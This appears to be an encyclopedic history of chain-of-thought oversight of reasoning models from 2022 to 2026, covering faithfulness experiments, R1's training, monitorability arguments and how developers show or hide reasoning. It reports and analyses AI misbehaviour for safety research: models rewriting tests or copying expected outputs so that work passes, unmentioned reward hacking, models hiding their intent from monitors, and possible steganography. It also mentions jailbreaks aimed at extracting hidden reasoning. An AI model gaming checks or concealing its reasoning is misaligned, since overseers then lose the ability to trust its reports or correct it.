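# Reasoning Models and the Rise of Chain-of-Thought Oversight, 2024 to 2026

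## Reading a model's reasoning before there were reasoning models

Chain-of-thought oversight means supervising an AI system by reading its chain of thought (CoT), the text a language model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Usually a second language model, called a CoT monitor, reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. The idea began as a research proposal in 2022 and became a working safeguard after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2022, models generally wrote a chain of thought only when prompted to.

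### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of them, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to lower the sum of −log *p*(next token | tokens so far) across that text. The sum falls as the model puts more probability on the tokens people actually wrote.

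Every token a model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. The model also computes internally at each token, in a fixed number of layers, and it can use those internal results when producing later tokens, even though they don't appear in the text. A chain of thought may therefore contain nearly all of the model's working or hardly any of it.

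Next-token training produces a model that continues text plausibly. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it answer questions well. The model generates responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. For the chat assistants of 2022 and 2023, the rewards came mostly from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. An outcome reward scores only the final result, such as whether a sum is right, and not the reasoning behind it.

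### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) showed that a prompt alone could get a large model to write out its working. The researchers put a handful of solved problems before the question they wanted answered. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the solved example gave only its answer, the model answered 27. When the example spelled out its steps (Roger has 5 tennis balls, two cans of three make 6 more, 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

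On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It helped little or not at all on problems that take a single step, and it didn't help models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also tried two variants, one with a row of dots in place of the reasoning and one with the reasoning after the answer. Both performed about as well as no reasoning, so the gain on these problems came from writing the steps before the answer.

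"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) described a chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but left open what computation supports an answer. The paper examined 50 chains that had ended in a correct answer and found 48 of them logically sound. This tested whether the steps were valid, but a model could write valid steps and still reach its answer another way.

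### The proposal of August 2022

On 3 August 2022 Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, posted *Externalized reasoning oversight* on the forum LessWrong. Lanham proposed having language models reason in text and overseeing them through that text. The aim was to catch reasoning that people would not approve of, such as planning to deceive them or gain power. Checking only a model's outputs would miss such reasoning whenever the outputs looked harmless.

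The plan required researchers to be able to test whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, build models that pass the tests, and then oversee the reasoning. Lanham admitted that "authentic" was still vague, but it had to cover whatever would justify trusting that bad reasoning could not go unnoticed. In practice, the reasoning had to be legible (a reader could follow it), complete (nothing important happened outside it), and causally responsible for the conclusion. The resulting models also had to be reasonably competitive, or nobody would choose them over the alternatives.

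Much of the post was a list of work to do. Researchers could change a step in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changed. They could build networks with fewer layers, which can do fewer sequential steps internally and so might depend more on the text. They could also train the model against a second network trained to extract the final answer from the model's internal state partway through the reasoning. If the second network fails, the answer probably isn't determined until the written reasoning reaches it.

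For oversight, Lanham imagined automated tools, possibly simpler than the model they monitored, that would scan the model's reasoning before it acted and block the action if something looked wrong. Developers might also train the model on human approval of its reasoning, but Lanham warned that rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning could teach the model to obfuscate or to hide messages inside innocent text (steganography). The reasoning would then be unreliable for the scanning tools.

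Commenters on the post raised several objections. The first was that a model that must explain everything will lose to one that doesn't have to, because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. The commenter who raised this called it a "legibility penalty" but exempted mathematics and programming, where the steps are easy to put into words. Another commenter replied that those domains might be enough, since so much of the economy already runs on text and code.

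A related worry was that rewarding a model for correct conclusions may make its reasoning drift away from ordinary language, because denser text carries more information per token and some useful concepts have no everyday words. Developers could penalise the drift by measuring how far the model's token probabilities stray from those of human text, but the commenter doubted that this would preserve more than the appearance of human reasoning. Lanham's plan offered no ready solution to this problem, which is directly relevant to models that learn from outcome rewards.

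Another objection held even if the written reasoning was completely honest. An AI might do great damage as a side effect of some large project without ever reasoning about harm, and the overseer would then have to foresee the damage without help from the text. Lanham accepted this and said the proposal dealt only with reasoning that people would disapprove of, so other failures would need other remedies.

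Ought, a research organisation then working on automated literature review, had been making a similar bet. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly from systems optimised end to end for their final results. In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought argued for the first kind because supervising the process works even for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as long-range forecasts, and leaves no outcome measure for a system to game. Ought wanted to split a question into subquestions and answer each in isolation, while Lanham left open the possibility of training the whole chain at once. Ought also recognised that process-based systems would face competition from end-to-end training, which can almost always improve a given metric but makes the components lose their separate meanings. End-to-end systems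 had already displaced structured ones in vision and language processing.

OpenAI's later paper *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on feedback for each reasoning step was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, though OpenAI did not know how far this result would apply beyond mathematics. Step-by-step feedback still rewards the content of the reasoning, so Lanham's warning about obfuscation applies to it too.

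### Faithfulness and monitorability

Lanham's term "authenticity" covered two properties that researchers later separated, faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from what it is allowed to see, whether a model did a particular thing.

Suppose a company asks a model to fix a program until it passes its tests, but the model rewrites a test so that the broken program passes. In its chain of thought, the model writes that the test is out of date and that it will change the expected value. Suppose also that this reason is false, because the model leaves equally old tests alone in other runs where the bug is easy to fix. The reasoning is then unfaithful about why the model changed the test. A monitor checking the reasoning for tampering would still catch the change immediately,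 so monitorability is high for that behaviour.

Suppose the model deletes a file along the way, and its reasoning faithfully records that the file appeared to be unused. Another team needed the file, but nothing in the model's computation or the monitor's view reflected that. The monitor therefore cannot detect the harm, even though the reasoning it reads is faithful. This is a small example of the side-effect objection from 2022. Monitorability always depends on the behaviour in question and on what the monitor can access, and faithfulness alone does not guarantee it.

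### The tests of 2023

Experiments in 2023 focused on faithfulness. Miles Turpin and colleagues added an irrelevant cue to the prompt, then checked whether it changed the model's answer and whether the chain of thought mentioned it. In one design, the correct choice in every solved example was "A". In another, the user suggested an answer, and the researchers analyzed the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Models shifted towards the cued answer and wrote justifications that didn't mention the cue. They also justified answers that were biased against particular demographic groups, without mentioning the bias.

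The size of the effect varied a good deal with the set-up. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Turpin's group measured a drop of 4.7 percentage points in accuracy from the "always A" prompts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' own rerun, on a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, produced a drop of only 1.2 points. They cautioned against comparing the two figures, partly because half of their tasks offered just two choices. A wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy far more, by 21.3 points with chain-of-thought prompting and by 16.6 points when the model saw solved examples and answered directly. The reasoning argued plausibly for the wrong answer, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw it mention the suggestion. Researchers still dispute how much it proves when reasoning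 leaves out a hint, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning one.

The other line of testing edited the reasoning itself, much as Lanham had suggested the year before. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked with a 175-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic and eight multiple-choice tasks, drawing 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short, four sentences on average. The main concern was post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already fixed. (*Post-hoc rationalization* is still one of the three failures examined in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026).)

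In the truncation test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. They plotted how often that answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain. They summarised the result as the area over this curve, which is zero if the model gives the same answer however much of its reasoning it has, and grows the more the answer depends on later steps. In the corruption test, they replaced one sentence with a version that contained a mistake, let the model continue from there, and measured the same area.

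| Task | Area over curve, truncation | Area over curve, added mistake | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three science tasks, including ARC Easy. One AQuA question asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned four or more. The model first gave the correct answer, 7.2%. When the experimenters changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and answered 4.67%, so the written step clearly affected the answer.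 An answer can depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning hardly improves accuracy, as happened on LogiQA.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether models used the reasoning text in ways a reader could not see. To check whether extra tokens helped by giving the model room for unseen computation, they put a string of dots in place of the reasoning, which did not improve accuracy. They also had another model paraphrase the reasoning, in case the exact wording carried a code, and this made little difference to accuracy on almost all tasks. These results were reassuring about the models of 2023, whose training had done little to encourage either behavior.

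On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, where the experimenters could control the difficulty, answers depended less on the reasoning as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues interpreted this as a decline in faithfulness as models become more capable. Samuel Bowman, a co-author, was more cautious in the forum discussion, saying that larger models gave less positive evidence of faithfulness, partly because of how the metric works. His reading seems safer, because a model that already gets 96% of its questions right has few answers left to change, whatever its reasoning is like. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledged that no one had an independent record of the model's internal process to check these scores against.

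Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same kinds of test on Ought's approach of answering subquestions in separate contexts. Corrupting a step changed the final answer on 33.6% of questions, compared with 9.6% for ordinary chains of thought, and a user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 9.2 points rather than 21.3. Without any planted bias, the more legible method was about four points less accurate on these questions, at 81.8% compared with 86.0% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

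### A safeguard with nothing to guard

By mid-2023, oversight of written reasoning was still speculative, and no live system depended on anyone reading the reasoning. Models wrote it when prompted to, often by imitating a few solved examples, and the next user could leave the prompt out. On many tasks, the model did not need the written reasoning to reach its answer. The experiments used exam-style questions, where a planted bias could lead a model to a wrong answer but there was no scheme for a monitor to uncover, so they gave little indication of how well monitoring would work on a system acting in the world.

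Lanham, posting as tamera, concluded from the results that one should test whether the reasoning is faithful on a given task, and not rely on it for oversight where it isn't. Bowman thought that the findings, together with Turpin's, painted "a pretty discouraging picture of standard CoT as a mechanism for oversight." He suggested looking for training methods that would produce something like a chain of thought with better guarantees of faithfulness. The training that changed the field a year later, with o1, was meant to get more answers right rather than to make the reasoning more faithful.

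## How reinforcement learning made written reasoning worth monitoring

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Its accompanying announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited the model's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught it to use its chain of thought productively. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians in the US, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The full o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Accuracy rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time o1 spent reasoning before it answered. OpenAI plotted both relationships against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

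OpenAI said o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI also taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. The company did not name its algorithm, explain what it rewarded or describe the training problems. It did say that, to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, it could not train the model to make that reasoning comply with policies or please users.

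In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki traces reasoning models to a project called RLSlow, whose results in mid-2023 first gave the team confidence that this kind of training would scale. He writes that OpenAI understood the potential of CoT monitoring as it developed the models, and that it hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect that reasoning from later pressure to look good. The September 2024 announcement partly supports his recollection. OpenAI wrote there that hidden reasoning offered a unique opportunity for monitoring, assuming it was faithful and legible, but this doesn't show that the company already held that view in 2023.

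### Training R1-Zero on results

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, giving outsiders a training recipe they could study. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, describes two models. R1-Zero was an experiment in reinforcement learning with almost nothing else added, and R1 was the product that followed from it.

DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers would normally fine-tune such a model to imitate worked examples before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover, partly because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked R1-Zero only to put its reasoning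 between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for using the tags correctly. The accuracy reward came from a fixed rule. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct.

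DeepSeek also decided against using a second neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems, because it had seen models exploit flaws in such scorers to get high scores without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. The decision also mattered for oversight because, as a side effect, no part of R1-Zero's reward depended on the content of its reasoning.

### How GRPO assigns credit

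To turn these rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its own researchers had introduced in 2024. For each question *q*, the model writes a group of outputs, each containing reasoning and an answer. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question. The scoring rules give output *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, and GRPO converts it into an advantage *A*ᵢ, which measures how much better that output did than the rest of its group:

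*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In a group of four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for each correct answer and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for each wrong one. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in a group of 16 is right, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, which gives the right answer +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. If all the answers get the same score, none is above or below the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

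Training then adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over the group and over many questions:

min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ) − β*D*ᵢ

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the probability the updated model gives output *i*, divided by the probability the model gave that output when generating it. Raising *ρ*ᵢ increases the quantity when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does when the advantage is negative. The clip function holds *ρ*ᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and taking the smaller of the two terms removes any gain from shifting the probability further once *ρ*ᵢ is outside that range in the favoured direction. The last term penalises distance from a reference copy of the model. If *x* is the reference copy's probability for the output divided by the current model's, then *D*ᵢ = *x* − log *x* − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

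The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log *p*(output | *q*) = Σ log *p*(token | *q*, earlier tokens)

Training makes an output more likely by increasing the terms of this sum, and it multiplies the push on every term by the same *A*ᵢ. In the four-answer example, every token of a correct output gets +1, from the first line of the reasoning to the answer itself. Whether the answer is correct therefore shapes the reasoning, even if no person or program reads that reasoning.

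This feedback is crude for a single output. If a correct solution contains an arithmetic slip that the model later catches, training makes both the slip and the correction more likely. But over thousands of groups, uncorrected slips appear more often in wrong answers, so training discourages them overall. The same process would reinforce cheating that works. Suppose a model writes that it will copy the expected outputs into its program instead of solving the problem, and the tests pass. The plan gets a positive advantage along with the code, so training gives the model no reason to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

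An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses another network to predict the final reward from partial outputs. Guo and colleagues found this poorly suited to long reasoning, since the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. They also pointed out that the algorithm's usual penalty builds up with each token, which may discourage long outputs.

In 2022, a commenter on Lanham's proposal suggested a penalty to limit drift from human language. The penalty in GRPO is similar but offers much less protection. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. A penalty measured against an updated reference can slow the drift, but it does not keep the reasoning close to the human text that the base model learned from.

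### Longer reasoning in two languages

R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. On MATH, a broader set of competition problems, its accuracy soon reached 90 to 95% on the easier levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

Its outputs also grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although it was not rewarded for length. Guo and colleagues counted words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more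 common after step 8,000.

DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped, so the extra room may account for some of that late increase. The model had also partly acquired the habit of checking before reinforcement learning began. Its earlier training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues believe this included many written-out solutions. Reinforcement learning could then favour the useful patterns among those the model could already produce. This helps explain why the reasoning was readable even though the training did not reward readability.

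The reasoning was not always readable, though. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which Guo and colleagues attribute to a base model trained mostly on those two languages. A correct answer earned the same reward whichever language the model reasoned in. This drift was mild, and a monitor that reads both languages could presumably still follow the reasoning.

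### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek wanted people to enjoy reading R1's output, and each of R1's four training stages affected the reasoning in some way besides rewarding the result.

R1's training began with a "cold start". DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's outputs, keeping those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this material. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and explain that it mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. Anyone monitoring R1 should therefore not treat its first-person style as evidence that its reasoning is candid.

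DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning with an additional reward for language consistency, equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. To measure the effect, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same with the reward, and coding results fell slightly.

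In the third stage, DeepSeek sampled new solutions from the resulting model and kept the correct ones. It threw out chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, so the next model would learn only from reasoning that looked tidy. DeepSeek combined the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples that remained with about 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation, then fine-tuned the base model on all of them. The mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens, much longer than the four-sentence chains that Lanham and colleagues had tested in 2023.

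The last stage combined the rule-based rewards and the language reward with two learned reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the text after the reasoning, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model scored both. R1 could therefore lose reward for reasoning that looked unsafe even when its answer was harmless, which is the kind of training OpenAI had ruled out for o1. DeepSeek used these two models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

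| Model | Training just completed | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Codeforces programming rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on accuracy and format | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1444 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on rewritten reasoning | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1534 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1687 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1746 |
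| R1 | Reinforcement learning with helpfulness and safety rewards added | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2029 |

The evidence that making reasoning readable lowers performance only slightly comes from one experiment on a much smaller model. At full size, R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%), but too much else changed between the two models to attribute either gap to readability.

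DeepSeek said this training cost about $294,000 in rented computing time, on top of the cost of the base model. It also fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 samples. This kind of training, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is called distillation, and it spread R1's way of writing out its reasoning to other models almost at once.

### Necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why training models on results might make their reasoning worth monitoring. When a user prompted a chat model in 2022 to write a chain of thought, that text was shaped by the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model wrote. Training on results treats the reasoning more like the model's internal calculations, which matter only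 insofar as they lead to a rewarded answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. The paper gives two reasons to expect this: sometimes the model needs to write such things down (necessity), and sometimes it tends to do so anyway (propensity).

The case for necessity rests on the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layer below computed for the current token and earlier ones. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward through the text. A result from the top of the stack can reach the bottom only when the model writes a token, which then enters the first layer as new input.

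In a transformer with 100 layers, a chain of dependent steps can be at most 100 layers long unless it passes through written text, however long the prompt is. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain grows to around 100,000 layers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each chosen token carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, so the model has to spread a complicated intermediate result over many tokens.

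The limit applies to steps that depend on each other, rather than to the total work. A model can add many numbers partly in parallel, by summing pairs at the same time. It usually can't work out the state of a program after a thousand steps this way, because each step needs the values left by the one before. Carrying out a long plan while responding to obstacles, avoiding detection and keeping track of what has already happened looks more like the second task. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. They add that people can understand this text by default, since the model learned from human language.

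R1-Zero's training fits this account, since reinforcement learning lengthened its reasoning and improved its accuracy most on the hardest problems. However, the architecture does not guarantee that people can understand the reasoning. A model could in principle use ordinary tokens to mean something human readers would not recognize, and only the habits it learned from human text make this less likely. Further reinforcement learning might weaken those habits.

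The argument fails most clearly when a task is easy enough to do without writing. On the easy science questions that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, the model did equally well with or without a chain of thought, so its written reasoning could have had no effect on its answers. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argued that researchers had overstated how unfaithful reasoning is because they concentrated on such tasks. He cited work by the evaluation group METR and by Google DeepMind suggesting that reasoning is more faithful on harder tasks.

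That is a fair criticism of using easy questions to judge monitoring of hard tasks, but monitoring could still miss harmful actions that are themselves easy. An AI system with access to a company's payments could misdirect money in a single short step. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that there may be more of them as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes work. A hard task can also include an easy harmful decision. A model might need 5,000 tokens of reasoning to design a program but none to decide to leave a weakness in it, so the decision would not appear in the reasoning the monitor reads.

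The boundary between easy and hard tasks also moves as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better prediction of text, to greater no-CoT capability, or what a model can do without writing any reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also compiles evidence for this link. The 100-layer calculation assumes a standard transformer, and it changes for designs with recurrent depth, which pass the same text through some layers several times before writing a token.

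### Propensity

Models often write down much more than they need to. R1 sometimes produces excessive reasoning for simple questions, and models caught cheating on a task have first written phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that another language model could detect this kind of cheating by reading the chain of thought. In many of these cases, the model could perhaps have cheated without writing anything about it.

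Pachocki argues that if developers reward only the outcome, training does not directly reward a model for concealing anything in its chain of thought. He recognises that this does not ensure disclosure, because a model may still have harmful tendencies that don't depend on the chain of thought and never appear in it. He thinks monitoring can cover the extra capability that a model gains by reasoning in text.

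Researchers can test propensity by asking a model to keep something out of its reasoning. Korbak said in his 2025 talk that models often failed to suppress information when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found the same even when the models knew they were being monitored. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer and when they had more training after the base-model stage. A model that cannot follow such an instruction will probably also struggle to hide a plan of its own.

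The result on training has not held generally. In its November 2026 work on the model lifecycle, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. Whether a model can hide things therefore depends on the model, and developers need to check again after each round of training.

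Rewarding or penalising what the reasoning says can also easily damage propensity. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. The safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small experimental run that applied training pressure directly to the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The starting share is also worrying, because the training had not yet had any effect.

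Less direct influences could have similar results. Korbak and colleagues mention length penalties, which might lead a model to skip important steps, and the possibility that a model becomes aware that someone reads its reasoning. By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported signs from the institute's tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

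Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of the misbehaviour seen in chains of thought appeared because the model needed to write it down, and how much because the model merely tended to. The distinction matters most when a monitor finds nothing. A clean, legible chain of thought is good evidence that the model had no harmful plan if such a plan would have taken thousands of written steps, but only weak evidence that the model is safe if it could have done the harm without writing anything.

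## What developers show, summarize or withhold

A developer can hide a model's reasoning from users and still read all of it. A commercial reasoning model writes its chain of thought on computers the developer controls, so a CoT monitor there can check the raw reasoning (the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it) before the user receives anything. The developer can then show the user the raw reasoning, replace it with a reasoning summary (a shorter account that a model writes for users) or send only the answer.

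A developer's own monitor can work whether the developer shows, summarizes or withholds the reasoning, so the choice mainly affects everyone else. Someone who receives only an answer can't check the reasoning for false assumptions or hidden plans, and has to rely on the developer to look for them and report them. Developers have let some outside evaluators read raw reasoning, but most researchers and business customers see what an ordinary user sees.

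### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning

OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning and withheld the raw text. In September 2024 it gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It did not elaborate on the first two. Keeping the option of monitoring meant not training the reasoning to follow company policy, so the raw text might contain things OpenAI would not allow in an answer and did not want users to see. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to partly offset them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer.

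This explains why OpenAI would hide some of the reasoning, but not why it would hide all of it. It could have filtered each chain of thought and withheld only the ones that broke its rules, without penalising the model for writing them. But users would then notice that the reasoning kept disappearing on sensitive questions. OpenAI published how often o1's summaries contained inappropriate content (0.06%) but gave no figure for the raw reasoning, so outsiders could not judge how much there was to hide.

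Some readers of the announcement suspected a commercial motive, because rivals could train their own models on the raw reasoning. They also noticed an apparent contradiction between OpenAI's statement that it could not train policy compliance into the chain of thought and its statement that it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI taught the model to consult the rules without penalising whatever else it wrote, but the announcement did not explain the method. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that customers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not see.

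OpenAI also tried to stop users from uncovering o1's reasoning. It emailed people who had probed the model, telling them to "halt this activity" and warning that they could lose access to it after further violations. Frank Landymore, writing in Futurism, took the threats as a sign that OpenAI had abandoned its early commitment to openness. 80 Level reported that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla was among those warned. He had been trying to jailbreak the model (use prompts to get around its restrictions) and said he was doing so for safety research.

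Two years later, in a footnote to *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called preventing distillation "a secondary reason" for hiding o1's reasoning and said that keeping the reasoning monitorable was explicitly the bigger priority throughout development. The 2024 announcement doesn't rank the two motives, and Pachocki has an interest in how the decision looks. Hiding the reasoning from everyone serves both purposes, so o1's design doesn't show which mattered more.

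The warning emails fit the commercial motive somewhat better. A researcher who reads a few chains of thought puts little pressure on OpenAI to clean them up, whereas a method for extracting the reasoning would help anyone who wanted to copy it. Or OpenAI may simply have objected to the jailbreaks. In August 2025, however, the company released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, whose raw reasoning anyone can read. It would hardly have done that if it objected to all copying, but these models were less capable than its best ones, so rivals had less to gain from copying them.

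### DeepSeek's visible reasoning

DeepSeek made the opposite choice when it released R1, four months after o1-preview. Its app showed users the reasoning as the model wrote it. Business customers received the reasoning through the API, which lets their programs send requests to the model. DeepSeek also published R1's weights (its trained parameters) under a licence that let others use R1's outputs to train their own models.

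Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withhold the reasoning, because anyone who runs the model receives every token it writes. A researcher with the weights can also stop R1 partway through a problem, change a sentence in its reasoning and let it continue, as Lanham and colleagues did with an internal Anthropic model in 2023. Outside researchers could not run this test on o1. Because R1's reasoning was available, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) could compare what it disclosed with what the reasoning of the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed on the same questions.

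R1 also gave users something to compare OpenAI's summaries with. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier summaries gave only a high-level overview, which made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. In February 2025, about two weeks after R1 came out, OpenAI introduced more detailed summaries for o3-mini. Both free and paying users received them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*.

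The new summaries were still not the raw reasoning. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said so in a post that Mezha (2025) quotes, calling them "a big step closer". OpenAI had added a step in which the model reviews the raw chain of thought, removes unsafe content and simplifies complicated ideas. This step can also translate the reasoning into the user's language. OpenAI presented this as a balance that let o3-mini think freely and then organise its thoughts for readers.

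### The move to summaries in 2025

Anthropic at first showed users the raw reasoning text. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said that visible reasoning would help users judge the model's answers and help researchers look for deception. It also said that the reasoning might seem more detached than Claude's usual writing because it had not been given Claude's character training. Anthropic treated the display as a research preview because it saw several risks, including that people trying to jailbreak Claude could learn from its reasoning. More speculatively, a model that learned in training that its thoughts would be shown might start to hide some of them.

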